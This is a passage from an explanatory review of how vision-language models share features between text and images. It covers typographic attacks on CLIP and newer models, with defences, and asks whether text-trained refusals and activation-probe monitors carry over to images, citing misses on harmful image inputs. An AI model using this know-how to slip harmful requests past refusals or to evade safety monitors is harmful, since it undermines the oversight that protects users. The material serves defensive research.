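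The paper also reports interventions in which English words steered the model's output even though the input was in another form. These interventions are stronger evidence than the lens because they show that later layers use the shared directions. Doshi's theory, described earlier, is one explanation for why such similarity would peak in the layers between input and output.

Studies disagree about how early in the network image tokens join this space. According to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), the common view, based on the logit lens, is that image tokens align with text from the middle to the late layers.

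*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested image tokens with dictionaries trained on text. If image tokens use the same features as text, a text dictionary should reconstruct them accurately from a few active entries. In a model built on Gemma-2-2B, image tokens in the early layers had high reconstruction errors and activated many entries, and they resembled text only in the deeper layers. In a model built on LLaMA, they didn't resemble text at any layer. Adding a constraint based on the dictionary made image tokens fit from the first layer, so late alignment results from ordinary training and is avoidable.

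Other results suggest that images and text begin to share features much earlier in the model. *LatentLens* (2026) compared image tokens with text activations from every layer, not just the matching layer. Even at the input to the language model, image tokens were most similar to text activations from middle layers, such as layer 8 or 16. When Qwen2-7B was combined with a SigLIP encoder, the closest text activations always came from layer 16, whichever layer the image tokens came from.

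The likely reason is that text and image tokens arrive in different states. A typed word enters as an entry from a lookup table and acquires its meaning in context over many layers. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) found that the nearest neighbors of early text tokens were variants of the same word rather than synonyms. An image token has already passed through an entire vision encoder, so it arrives with much of its meaning worked out. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) cut off the vision encoder after each layer in turn and used the logit lens to read words from the resulting image tokens. With only the shallow to middle encoder layers, these words identified the objects in the picture no better than chance. The exact categories emerged only with the deeper encoder layers.

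The findings are easier to reconcile if the encoder has already done some of the processing before an image reaches the language model. Suppose an image token for a dog enters the language model in roughly the form that the word "dog" will reach at layer 16. A text dictionary from layer 2 will fit the token badly, because text has a different form at that layer. The logit lens will also fail, because the form at layer 16 is still some way from the output format. Comparing the token with text at every layer will reveal the match. On this account, images seem to move towards text partly because text representations become more like image representations in later layers.

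The match may still be loose, because *LatentLens* reports the nearest text even when it is far away. An offset common to all image tokens could also raise the error of a text-trained dictionary, even if text and images shared the same directions for individual concepts.

Models also differ. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* reports that image tokens partly align even with the vectors for individual input words, whereas Schwettmann and colleagues found no match. This could be because BEIT was trained without captions. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) examined image tokens without comparing them to words. It used independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which activations vary independently, and measured the share of these directions that responded selectively to one kind of object. The share fell from the early to the middle layers in Gemma, LLaVA and Qwen. It rose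 again in the deeper layers of Gemma and LLaVA but stayed low in Qwen. Where the share fell, information about objects could have been spread over more directions rather than lost.

### Counting visual, text and multimodal neurons

*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* classified every feed-forward neuron in two models, using 23,000 images with detailed descriptions. For each neuron, the researchers took the 50 image-text pairs that activated it most and rescaled its activations to run from 0 to 10. A pair counted as visual if the neuron's activation exceeded 2 on more than four image tokens, as textual if it exceeded 3 on more than two text tokens, and as multimodal if both were true. The table shows how many neurons had more than 80% of their pairs in one category.

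| Type of neuron | LLaVA 1.5 (352,256 neurons) | InternVL 2.5 (458,752 neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Text | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Multimodal | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Weak response to both | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| No clear type | 69.2% | 69.5% |

Most neurons had no clear type, so the share of multimodal neurons depends heavily on the 80% cutoff. InternVL 2.5 had more visual neurons and fewer text neurons than LLaVA. The researchers suggest this is because InternVL 2.5 put more emphasis on visual data, including video, and because its training adjusted the whole model.

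In both models, the clearest visual and text neurons were concentrated in the early and middle layers, and the clearest multimodal neurons in the late ones. But every text in the test described the picture beside it. By the late layers, attention may have copied information from the picture into the text tokens, so a neuron active on the word "doughnut" may be responding partly to the photograph. Testing the neurons on text without images would remove this problem.

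The layers in which neurons are found can also depend on the search method. Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, compared three methods on MiniGPT-4, which attaches a vision encoder to Llama-2. Their own method erased an object from a photograph, filled in the background, and identified neurons whose activations changed. It then kept those with a large gradient effect on the object's name, which were mostly in the middle and later layers. Schwettmann's method found neurons in earlier layers, while a third method, which scores neurons by their activations and output weights, found them overwhelmingly in the last layer.

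Sato and Takagi then added noise to each set of neurons while the model wrote captions. Noise in their own set removed the object from the caption most effectively. Noise in Schwettmann's set also removed it but damaged the rest of the caption more, in one case reducing it to a string of repeated letters. The last-layer neurons had a weaker effect. A neuron near the output can strongly promote a word without being essential to recognizing the object, so "multimodal neuron" can refer to neurons with different roles.

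Evidence from dictionaries in the same kind of model is more limited. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) found that images and text about the same concept activated some of the same dictionary entries in LLaVA 1.5. Features specific to vision also persisted through the early layers of the language model. The researchers describe these results as preliminary and qualitative.

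### Which experts do text and images use?

Late fusion adds images to a language model that has already learned its features, whereas a native model learns its features from text and images together. If the native model is a mixture of experts, its routing also shows which weights each modality ends up using.

In a transformer layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces that feed-forward network with several sub-networks, called experts. A router sends each token to the experts it scores highest, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The training loss usually includes a term that penalizes uneven use of the experts. Experts are not assigned to text or images in advance unless the designers choose to do so.

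Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, examined a model with eight experts per layer, one of which processed each token. It used about a billion parameters per token, had trained on 300 billion tokens, and received images as barely processed patches. If p is the share of text among the tokens an expert handles, the expert's specialization is

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

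An expert that handles text and images equally scores 0, and one that handles only one of them scores 1. A 75% to 25% split scores 0.19, and a 90% to 10% split scores 0.53. The average score was high in the early layers, fell in the middle, and rose again in the final layers. Captioned images and web documents that mix text with pictures showed the same pattern. Shukor and colleagues suggest that the middle layers hold more abstract features useful for both text and images.

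A year later, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, found a different pattern in a model with 13.5 billion parameters. It had 256 experts per layer, 16 of which processed each token, and had trained on a trillion tokens. For each expert, they calculated R, the fraction of a modality's expert selections that went to that expert, and then

S = (R_text − R_image) / (R_text + R_image).

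An expert counted as a text expert if S was above 0.5, meaning it was used more than three times as often for text as for images. It counted as a vision expert if S was below −0.5, and as multimodal if S was in between. Text experts dominated the early layers, while vision and multimodal experts became more common with depth. Most experts across the whole network were text experts, despite a penalty for uneven use.

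Both profiles show little sharing in the early layers. They differ near the output, where specialization rose in the first model while multimodal experts became more common in the second. Differences between the measures could explain part of this. If vision experts replace text experts in a layer, the counts in Tong's categories change, but Shukor's average score can stay the same. The growth in multimodal experts is harder to explain this way, because an expert at the edge of Tong's multimodal category would score only 0.19 on Shukor's measure if both modalities supplied the same number of tokens.

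Differences between the models probably matter more. Shukor's model produced only text. In its last layer, the feed-forward output for most image tokens affects no prediction, so training does little to route those tokens to the experts that predict words. Tong's model also generated images, so its last layers had to produce useful outputs for both modalities.

The inputs differed too. Shukor's early layers had to extract edges, textures and shapes from raw patches. Tong's images had already passed through SigLIP 2, a frozen vision encoder. A linear classifier identified the contents of ImageNet photographs from the encoder's output with 86.3% accuracy, and accuracy rose only slightly through the layers of Tong's transformer. Images therefore needed little processing in the transformer's early layers, which would explain why few experts there specialized in vision.

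The number of experts each token uses may also matter. A token with one expert must use either one that serves both modalities or one that serves only its own, while a token with 16 can use some of each. Tong's model also had one always-active expert reserved for each modality, which could have handled some of the specialized work and let text and images share the other experts. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

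### Common experts don't guarantee common features

These studies measure shared parameters. An expert that handles both photographs of dogs and the word "dog" can still store the two along different directions, as Chameleon's common layers keep text and images in largely separate subspaces. Conversely, a text expert and a vision expert can both write "dog" along the same direction for later layers to read, because every expert adds its output to the token's running activation.

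Tong and colleagues also compared the experts used for captioning images with those used for generating them. In every layer examined, how often each expert was selected for one task correlated at 0.90 or higher with how often it was selected for the other. They conclude that the model developed a unified visual representation for both tasks. The correlation shows that the tasks use the same weights, but establishing a unified representation would require a further test, such as checking whether a probe trained on one task works on the other.

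Designers can also decide part of what is shared. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model in which text and vision share a pool of 128 experts but each also has its own always-active expert. The paper contrasts this design with ERNIE 4.5, which separates the whole pool by modality. In Tong's experiments, giving each modality its own always-active expert improved text prediction only slightly compared with sharing one.

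### Which weights are worth sharing?

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, from researchers at Meta, tested the parts of a transformer separately. They trained models from scratch on 50 billion text tokens and 50 billion image tokens, and varied whether text and images shared or had separate copies of the feed-forward networks, attention, and the final normalization, which rescales activations before the output. They compared each version with models trained on only text or only images.

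They measured text performance by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, and image performance by the error in generating images. Negative numbers in the table are improvements over training on one modality.

| Components separated by modality | Change in text perplexity | Change in image error |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.272 | +0.0537 |
| Feed-forward networks | −0.211 | −0.0168 |
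| Feed-forward networks and attention | −0.045 | −0.0064 |
| All three | about 0 | about 0 |

Joint training with everything shared gave worse results than training on one modality. Using separate feed-forward networks for text and images made joint training better than single-modality training, but separating attention as well removed most of that gain. Separating normalization along with the feed-forward networks also reduced the gain. The researchers suggest that attention and normalization connect the modalities, while separate feed-forward networks keep their different requirements from interfering.

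Separate feed-forward networks also add parameters. With them, the study's usual model has 2.3 billion parameters in total but uses only 1.5 billion for each token, the size of the fully shared version. The improvement from separating these networks could therefore come partly from extra capacity. Separating attention adds still more parameters, so extra capacity can't explain why it hurt. But this version also stopped text and images from attending to each other, so the harm could come from losing shared attention weights, losing that exchange of information, or both. All the runs used a single random seed.

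The experiment used deliberately simple data to make the differences between designs larger. The images were single-color backgrounds when the researchers measured the effect on web text, and the text was repeated single letters when they measured the effect on photographs. A blue rectangle and a web page share almost no concepts, so the gains can't come from merging concepts such as "dog". They may come from something more general, such as learning to handle regular sequences, and they don't show which components hold shared concepts.

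Fixed separation isn't necessarily best either. Shukor and colleagues compared learned routing with a version that sent all text to one feed-forward network and all images to another. Learned routing performed clearly better on captioned images and mixed web documents.

### Simple data helped and complex data competed

The Meta researchers kept the web text the same and varied the visual data trained with it, using separate feed-forward networks throughout. Plain backgrounds lowered text perplexity by 0.211 compared with training on text alone, and images of random noise lowered it by 0.183. Video raised it by 0.052 and natural photographs raised it by 0.075. A control run that processed the second modality but ignored its errors gave results close to the single-modality baseline, so extra training steps don't explain the gains.

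Every kind of text the researchers tried improved image generation, but repeated letters helped more than real web text. They conclude that training on two modalities always has some benefit, but that complex data in both creates competition for capacity, which can outweigh the benefit. The earlier argument for merging also relied on limited capacity, but in these experiments limited capacity worsened performance, and nothing indicates that it made the network merge its features.

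Tong and colleagues found less competition. In their longer runs, which used 520 billion text tokens and as many multimodal tokens, adding video without captions slightly improved prediction of web text, but adding captioned images made it worse. They attribute this to the captions, which are worded differently from ordinary web pages, rather than to the images. Captions can't fully explain the Meta result, because most of the image training in that study used no text. The two studies' runs differed in length and visual data, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

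Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, tried to separate competition for capacity from other effects of mixing data. They trained mixtures of experts on text, images and audio in 268 experiments. Their formula replaces a model's number of parameters N with an effective number for each modality,

N_eff = N · exp(c(1 − h)),

where h is that modality's share of the training data. A negative c means that the other modalities take up capacity. If c were −0.5, for example, a model trained on 80% text would predict text as if it had about 90% of its parameters. A second term describes how much each modality's data helps or hurts the learning of another. Text and images interfered with each other, images interfered most with audio, and audio had almost no effect on either. Both terms come from fitting prediction errors, so they can't reveal whether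 the modalities share any particular feature.

### Joining early in the network or early in training

Shukor and colleagues varied how early in the network text and images meet, training all their models from scratch. Some models had a separate image encoder (late joining), while others sent image patches almost directly into the common transformer (early joining). The two designs reached similar errors for the same amount of computation, with a slight advantage for early joining in smaller models. After fine-tuning, models with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 47.6 on a set of visual question-answering tests with early joining and 46.8 with late joining. Sharing layers from the start therefore made little difference to performance, even though it gives the network more opportunity to share features.

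The Meta experiments varied when images entered training. Each model trained on a trillion tokens, of which the first 0 to 800 billion were text only. Longer text-only phases led to worse results on nearly all visual tasks, but they also left fewer visual tokens, since only half of the remaining data was visual. The number of visual tokens fell from about 500 billion with no text-only phase to about 100 billion with the longest one.

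A second experiment removed this problem by giving every model the same 200 billion tokens of mixed training after its text-only phase. The image feed-forward networks started from random weights in every model. After a longer text-only phase, their outputs were smaller and less attention went to image tokens, whether the model was generating images or describing them. The researchers call this "vision laziness" and argue that a well-trained language model can remove much of the error using text alone. This resembles the earlier cases where a quickly learned modality left little for the other to learn.

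These measurements show how active the visual pathway is, but not what its features mean. Its activity level doesn't determine whether it uses the same directions as text. Testing whether early joint training produces more shared features would require training probes on one modality and testing them on the other in each of these models.

### Can a model draw what it has only learned to describe?

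The Meta study's most direct test of shared concepts used CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered scenes of simple objects. The model learned understanding by captioning scenes and answering questions about them, and generation by producing scenes from descriptions. The researchers removed one concept, such as yellow, from one task and kept it in the other to test, for example, whether a model that had learned about yellow only from captions and questions could produce a yellow cube on request.

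Colors and shapes did not transfer between understanding and generation in either direction, and accuracy was about as low as when the concept was missing from both tasks. Spatial relations, size and the number of objects transferred partly from understanding to generation. From generation to understanding, only counting showed a slight benefit.

One possible explanation is that a model can build a new relation or count from familiar parts. If it has drawn spheres and cubes in many positions, it has the parts for a sphere behind a cube, even if no generation example described that relation, but it lacks part of what it needs to draw a yellow object if it has never drawn anything yellow. The tests used 100 prompts or questions per concept, so small differences could be due to chance.

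By default, the study's models used the same frozen encoder and the same transformer weights for images in both tasks. If the CLEVR models followed this design, sharing parameters and an input format wasn't enough to make a color learned in one task usable in the other. The model could still have stored yellow along the same direction for both tasks if the steps that turn that direction into an image, or into a word, remained untrained.

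Further training gave some support to this second possibility, but only in one direction. The researchers restored the missing color or shape and trained the models for another 2,000 steps. Models that had already generated the concept learned to answer questions about it much faster than models that had never encountered it, and their accuracy averaged 13 to 27 percentage points higher over those steps. Models that had only learned to describe a color gained almost no head start in generating it, and those that had only learned to describe a shape gained a small head start.

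## How can shared features let one modality mislead a model about another?

When a network stores a concept once for several forms of input, evidence in one form counts as evidence in the others. If the written word "goose" and a picture of a goose activate the same feature, a note reading "goose" stuck to a cat can lead the model to report a goose. Researchers call this a typographic attack. When merging is incomplete, a model that has learned to refuse a harmful request in typed text may fail to refuse the same request in an image. More sharing should reduce these failures but make typographic attacks worse.

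When CLIP classifies a photograph, a written label in it can outweigh the object shown. Suppose a photograph of a cat has a similarity of 0.27 to the text "cat" and 0.20 to "goose". At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, the odds are e⁷, or about 1,100 to 1, in favor of "cat". If adding a label that reads "goose" to the photograph raises its similarity to "goose" by 0.09, the odds become e², or about 7 to 1, in favor of "goose". The similarity to "cat" is still 0.27, but the score for "goose" is now higher, and it doesn't show whether the evidence for a goose came from feathers or from letters.

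### The 2021 attacks on CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues put handwritten labels on household objects such as an apple, which often changed how CLIP classified them. To measure the effect, they added eight copies of a word, always in the same positions, to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's first choice to the target class. Without added text, the model classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly.

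| Added text | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

The text changed only about 7% to 8% of the pixels. The researchers selected these attacks because they worked, finding some by looking for neurons that responded to particular text and others by trying short class names. The success rates in the table therefore don't show how well an average word would do.

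The classifier in this test was a linear probe on the image encoder, so it didn't use CLIP's text encoder. Three of the four texts also weren't the name of the target class. OpenAI traced the piggy bank result to a "finance" neuron that responded to piggy banks and to a string of dollar signs. A classifier that had learned to use this neuron for piggy banks would also respond to the dollar signs. This resembles the carried-probe test, with written words as the new input. It is less strict, because some photographs of waste containers probably have "trash" written on them, and the classifier could have learned the word from those.

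### Where the written word joins the picture

The image encoders in most newer CLIP models are transformers. They divide a picture into patches and gather information from the patches into one summary token, which becomes the image embedding. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained two probes on this token at every layer, one to identify the object in a photograph and the other to identify a word the researchers had written over it. The object probe improved gradually with depth. The word probe did poorly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99% accuracy at the last layer in every model.

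A few attention heads carry the word into the summary token. Each layer has several heads, which copy information from the patches in parallel, and the layer adds up their contributions. Hufe and colleagues measured how much of each head's attention went to the part of the picture with writing. Making the highest-scoring heads take less of their information from the patches weakened the written word's effect on the model's answer, and making them take more strengthened it.

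Reading and object recognition therefore take partly separate paths through the encoder and meet in the summary token, so researchers can remove much of a label's influence without stopping the encoder from recognizing the object.

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined more closely what these heads respond to. They trained a sparse dictionary with a separate encoder for each head and ranked the heads by how much their features depended on patches with writing. Replacing real words with scrambled characters barely changed the ranking in a small CLIP model (a rank correlation of 0.98) and changed it moderately in a larger one (0.79). The heads seem to respond to the appearance of writing, whether or not it means anything.

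The attacks may depend on a word's meaning, its appearance or both. To separate the two, Wang and Ma (2025) built a dataset in *Textural or Textual* in which some word pairs have similar meanings but look different, and others look alike but have different meanings. If meaning drives the attacks, a synonym should mislead the model about as well as the original word, whereas a lookalike should work better than a synonym if appearance drives them. Wang and Ma analyzed the model layer by layer and found that spelling and meaning compete in the early layers. The success of "meow" suggests that associations matter in at least some cases, since the word looks nothing like "Siamese cat".

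### How easily does writing mislead newer models?

For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs of objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. They also made a copy of each photograph with the writing covered. The models had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Across 99 CLIP-type models, the visible writing lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average.

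| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder used in LLaVA | 99% | 34% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 98% | 58% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | 99% | 58% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99% | 85% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 99% | 52% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 97% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% |

CLIP's 34% is well below chance, so the writing pulled its answers towards the wrong word rather than only making the picture harder to recognize. The last two models date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, so these figures don't describe the best current models.

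The LLaVA results show that a vulnerable encoder doesn't by itself determine how often a model is misled. All three versions use the same CLIP encoder, but the largest was right far more often than the other two. LLaVA's language model receives tokens for individual image patches instead of a single summary, so information about the object can still reach it. Westerhoff and colleagues also found that larger language models were better at understanding the writing in the images. A model can therefore become both better at reading and harder to mislead, if it learns which evidence the question is about.

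Training data matters too. The group compared models with the same CLIP architecture trained on ten different datasets. With the writing visible, the models' accuracy ranged from 68% to 92%. The datasets differed in both size and filtering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

Newer open-weight models still make many mistakes on harder questions. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested several on multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading text. Average accuracy was 70% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 58% for InternVL3.5-8B and 48% for Gemma 3 12B. Some of these errors would probably occur without the misleading text, so the figures don't show how often the attack succeeded.

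### What does it cost to suppress reading?

*Dyslexify* switches off the reading heads one at a time, starting with those that attend most to writing. It keeps each change that helps under attack and stops before accuracy on ordinary photographs falls by more than about one point. In five CLIP models, it switched off between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads.

Hufe and colleagues also tested how well the models could still read by having them match pictures of words to the right entry in a short list. As a simpler alternative to switching off heads, they ran a text detector on each picture and blurred any text it found.

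| CLIP model | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, heads off | Attacked, text blurred | Word reading, before | Word reading, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 47% | 67% | 69% | 56% | 25% |
| ViT-L | 52% | 72% | 75% | 66% | 36% |
| ViT-H | 54% | 75% | 80% | 64% | 51% |
| ViT-G | 47% | 69% | 80% | 65% | 51% |
| ViT-bigG | 62% | 79% | 81% | 75% | 54% |

Switching off the heads recovered much of the lost accuracy, but word reading fell by 12 to 31 points. Blurring worked better against the attacks in all five models and barely affected accuracy on ordinary photographs. But it has to run on every picture, and it removes any useful text the detector finds.

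Losing the ability to read matters little in some applications. Hufe and colleagues tested a CLIP model that diagnoses skin lesions, a task that should depend only on the photograph. On one set of melanoma images, misleading text lowered accuracy from 84% to 62%, and switching off the reading heads restored it to 81%. The same change would not suit a model that has to read road signs or medicine labels.

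Later methods find the reading heads without labelled photographs. Liu and colleagues tested two of these methods on the same five model sizes in their second paper of 2026. On a set of 1,000 attack images, average accuracy rose from 55% to about 70% with either method. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 1.0 point with the first method and 0.4 with the second, although the largest model lost 3.3 points with the first.

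The group reduced this loss by switching off a head only when its output was much stronger than usual for pictures without text. The largest model then lost only 0.4 points. This helps on pictures that contain no writing, but a useful sign could cause the head to be switched off just as a misleading one could. Liu and colleagues did not measure the loss in reading ability.

The same approach has helped text-generating models much less. In their earlier paper, Liu and colleagues switched off reading heads in the vision encoders of seven such models, and average accuracy under attack rose by between 0 and 1.7 points. In their later paper, switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers worked about as well on the easy and medium questions. On the hard ones, switching off the reading heads gave 28 more correct answers out of 3,166 than switching off random heads. There is therefore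 little evidence that the method finds a distinct reading route that causes most of these models' errors. In CLIP, by contrast, switching off random heads was an unreliable substitute and lowered accuracy under attack on average in three of the five models.

A better solution would let a model use writing when it is relevant and ignore it otherwise. *Read or Ignore?* (2025) tested this with matched questions about the same scene, some requiring the model to read the text and others requiring it to ignore the text. It found that recent models and existing defences failed to balance the two, and proposed training on examples of both kinds.

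*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) gives the image encoder an instruction about what to represent. When the researchers wrote the name of one ImageNet class on a photograph of another, the accuracy of ordinary models fell to 48.31%. An instruction to ignore the text made their encoder more robust, while a different instruction made it represent the text, so the instruction determined which information entered the embedding. Sharing the meaning of "goose" between words and pictures is therefore less of a problem if the network also keeps track of whether the evidence came from a written word or a pictured object.

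### Does closing the modality gap make a model more robust?

The modality gap is the offset that separates image embeddings from typed-text embeddings. A written label and the object beside it belong to the same image, so both affect an embedding on the image side of the gap. The gap therefore can't be used to distinguish the label's effect from the object's.

Chowers and colleagues studied a different kind of robustness, which is whether a model gives the same answer after small random changes to its embeddings. A simple example shows why a gap makes this harder. Suppose two captions are at (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0), and an image is at (0.03, g), where g is the size of the gap. The first caption is closer to the image, with a squared distance of 0.0049 + g², against 0.0169 + g² for the second.

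Suppose an error moves the second caption by 0.01 towards the image along the gap, g. Its squared distance from the image changes by −0.02g + 0.0001. With a gap of 0.8, the squared distance falls by about 0.016, which is enough to make the second caption the closer one. With no gap, it changes by only 0.0001 and the first caption remains closer. The same error therefore matters more when the image is far from the captions.

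The group tested this by adding random noise to the text embeddings of several models, using 100 noise samples for each gap size. In both classification and visual question answering, the models' answers changed less often when the gap was smaller. Closing the gap also made answers more stable when the embeddings were rounded to a limited set of values, which saves storage.

Changing the caption template can lower a model's classification accuracy by more than six points. When the researchers reworded the possible answers to questions about pictures, closing the gap also improved accuracy. Their theory doesn't fully explain this improvement, because rewording moved the text embeddings mostly in directions unrelated to the gap.

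None of these experiments involved misleading labels, and the method alone couldn't correct an error caused by one. The shift preserves the ranking of the captions, so if a label has put "goose" ahead of "cat", "goose" stays ahead. The wrong answer would even become more stable by the group's own measure of robustness. Retraining a model to have a smaller gap changes more than the offset, so its effect on typographic attacks would have to be tested separately.

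### When safety training on text doesn't cover images

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and much of that training can consist of typed text. Whether a model also refuses the same requests in images depends on how similarly it represents the two forms. Suppose that training links refusal to a "harmful request" direction in text activations, and that the model refuses when an input's score, its projection onto that direction, exceeds 0.6. A typed request with a strength of 1 scores 1. An image of the request with the same strength scores only 0.5 if its direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the text direction, so the model doesn't refuse. In a real model, refusal depends on many features and layers, but partial overlap could have the same effect.

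A model has to understand a request in an image to carry it out, so it can't represent the text and image forms of a request completely separately. For the model to comply with a request it should refuse, the image must activate the features used to follow the request but activate the ones that trigger refusal too weakly.

Hufe and colleagues cite several studies in which text inside images got past the safety filters of vision-language models. Those studies show that the problem exists, but not that incomplete merging causes it. The closest evidence on the mechanism is indirect. In Wu and colleagues' tests, training on text and images separately did little to help models relate the two, and in the Meta study's rendered scenes, colors learned in one task didn't carry over to another. These results make incomplete merging a plausible cause, but they don't confirm it because neither experiment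 measured refusals.

At least two other causes are possible. The further training needed to add vision to a language model could weaken its refusals in general, in which case it would also refuse fewer typed requests than before. The model might instead misread the image, which researchers could check by having it transcribe the text.

Removing the writing from an image should help with both weaknesses, so the success of a defence like blurring can't show which one was responsible. Other tests would give different results for each:

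| Test | Too much merging | Incomplete merging |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model the same content as typed text | It can still mislead the model | The model handles it correctly |
| Apply a probe trained on text to the image version | The probe responds strongly | The probe responds weakly |
| Strengthen the relevant text direction while the model processes the image | The error gets worse | The model refuses more often |
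| Add matched image examples to safety training, without teaching the model to ignore labels | Little change in typographic errors | The model refuses more often |

The third test is the most informative because it changes the model's internal state instead of only measuring it. It would need a random direction of equal strength as a control, since any large disturbance can make a model stop answering. Researchers would also have to check that harmless image requests still get normal answers, because a model that refuses everything would appear to pass.

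One model can have both weaknesses. Its text and image features for "goose" might overlap enough for a label to mislead it, while its features for a harmful request overlap only partly. If common, visible concepts merge first, many of the concepts that matter for safety may merge late or not at all, because captions rarely describe pictures as showing deception or intent to cause harm.

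## Does a monitor built on text still work on images?

Developers don't have to rely only on a model's own refusals. They can also attach a monitor that reads the model's activations and raises an alarm when it detects harmful or deceptive content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes how to do this with a linear probe while the model is still writing its answer. At each token, the probe calculates

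p = σ(w · x + b),

where x is the model's activation, w and b are learned weights, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Smoothing the scores over consecutive tokens keeps a single odd token from setting off the alarm. A dictionary entry for harmful content can do the same job if its activation triggers the alarm above some threshold.

Such a monitor takes little extra compute to run, because the model has already computed the activations. Collecting labelled examples takes more work, and harmful images are much harder to collect than harmful text. If a model encodes "harmful request" along the same direction in both modalities, a monitor trained on text also works on images, without needing labelled images. Otherwise, it can miss harmful images without anyone noticing, because it gives them the same low scores as harmless ones.

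### The score of a text probe on an image

Suppose that w has length one and points along the text direction for "harmful request". A text that contains the concept with strength s then scores s. An image with the same strength scores

s · cos θ + c,

where θ is the angle between the text and image directions, and c is a constant that comes from the offset between the modalities.

Take a cosine of 0.49, the average that Lee and colleagues measured for object categories in contrastive embeddings. The figure is only an illustration here, because the monitors in this section read the activations of generative models. As in the earlier refusal example, a threshold of 0.6 catches a harmful text of strength 1 but misses an image of the same strength, which scores only 0.49 if there is no offset. The offset can change this result in either direction:

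| Offset c | Harmless image (s = 0) | Harmful image (s = 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.19 | Harmful image missed |
| 0 | 0 | 0.49 | Harmful image missed |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.69 | Both correct |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.19 | False alarm on the harmless image |

Testing only on harmful images would show perfect detection in the last two rows, even though the monitor in the last row flags every image. Testing only on harmless images would show no errors in the first two rows.

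Real scores also vary from input to input. If their standard deviation is 0.2 and there is no offset, the monitor misses about 2% of harmful texts but 71% of harmful images. Lowering the threshold for images to 0.245, halfway between the average scores of harmful and harmless images, reduces the misses to 11% but also flags 11% of harmless images. The smaller cosine brings the scores of the two groups closer together, and changing the threshold does not separate them.

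### Safety features that respond to pictures

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were trained only on text, and they contained several entries that a monitor might use. Templeton and colleagues found one that was active on code with security vulnerabilities and on pictures of people bypassing security measures. Another was active on discussions of software backdoors and on pictures of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders and jewelry concealing a USB drive. When the researchers held the first entry at five times its maximum activation, the model wrote code with a memory bug. Strengthening the second made the model write a backdoor.

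These entries therefore respond to quite abstract concepts in both text and images, but the evidence is again a few selected pictures, with no rates of misses or false alarms. The backdoor entry was also active on ordinary advertisements for monitoring software, so it seems to represent concealed access in general, which is often legal.

Templeton and colleagues also encountered something like the offset. Some features were strongly active on many pictures regardless of content. To find the features specific to a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, they had to discard those that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. They state that their work doesn't show that any of the features are useful for safety.

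### A text probe that called most harmful inputs safe

In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) applied a text-based safety probe to images in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. They collected harmful and harmless requests, each pairing a question with a picture. In some, the harm depends on the combination, such as a question about how to make "this product" beside a picture of a bomb. They then replaced each picture with a caption to make a text-only version with similar content.

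| Probe trained on | Tested on | Accuracy in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Text only | about 90% |
| Text only | Text with images | about 60% |
| Text with images | Text with images | about 65% |

Guessing would give about 50%. The text probe classified about 95% of the harmless image inputs as safe. It also classified about 70% of the harmful ones as safe, which a developer who checked only for false alarms would have missed.

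Zou and colleagues attribute the misses to an offset, because adding an image moved activations towards the side that the text probe classifies as safe. The further the activations for a harmful request moved in that direction, the more often the models complied. But the last row of the table suggests that the offset doesn't explain all the misses. A probe trained on image inputs could have learned any offset and any direction, yet it gained only about five points. In these models, most of the information that the probe used in text was either missing from the image activations or not available to a linear probe. The captions may also have made the text version easier, because a caption can state what the model would otherwise have to recognize in the picture.

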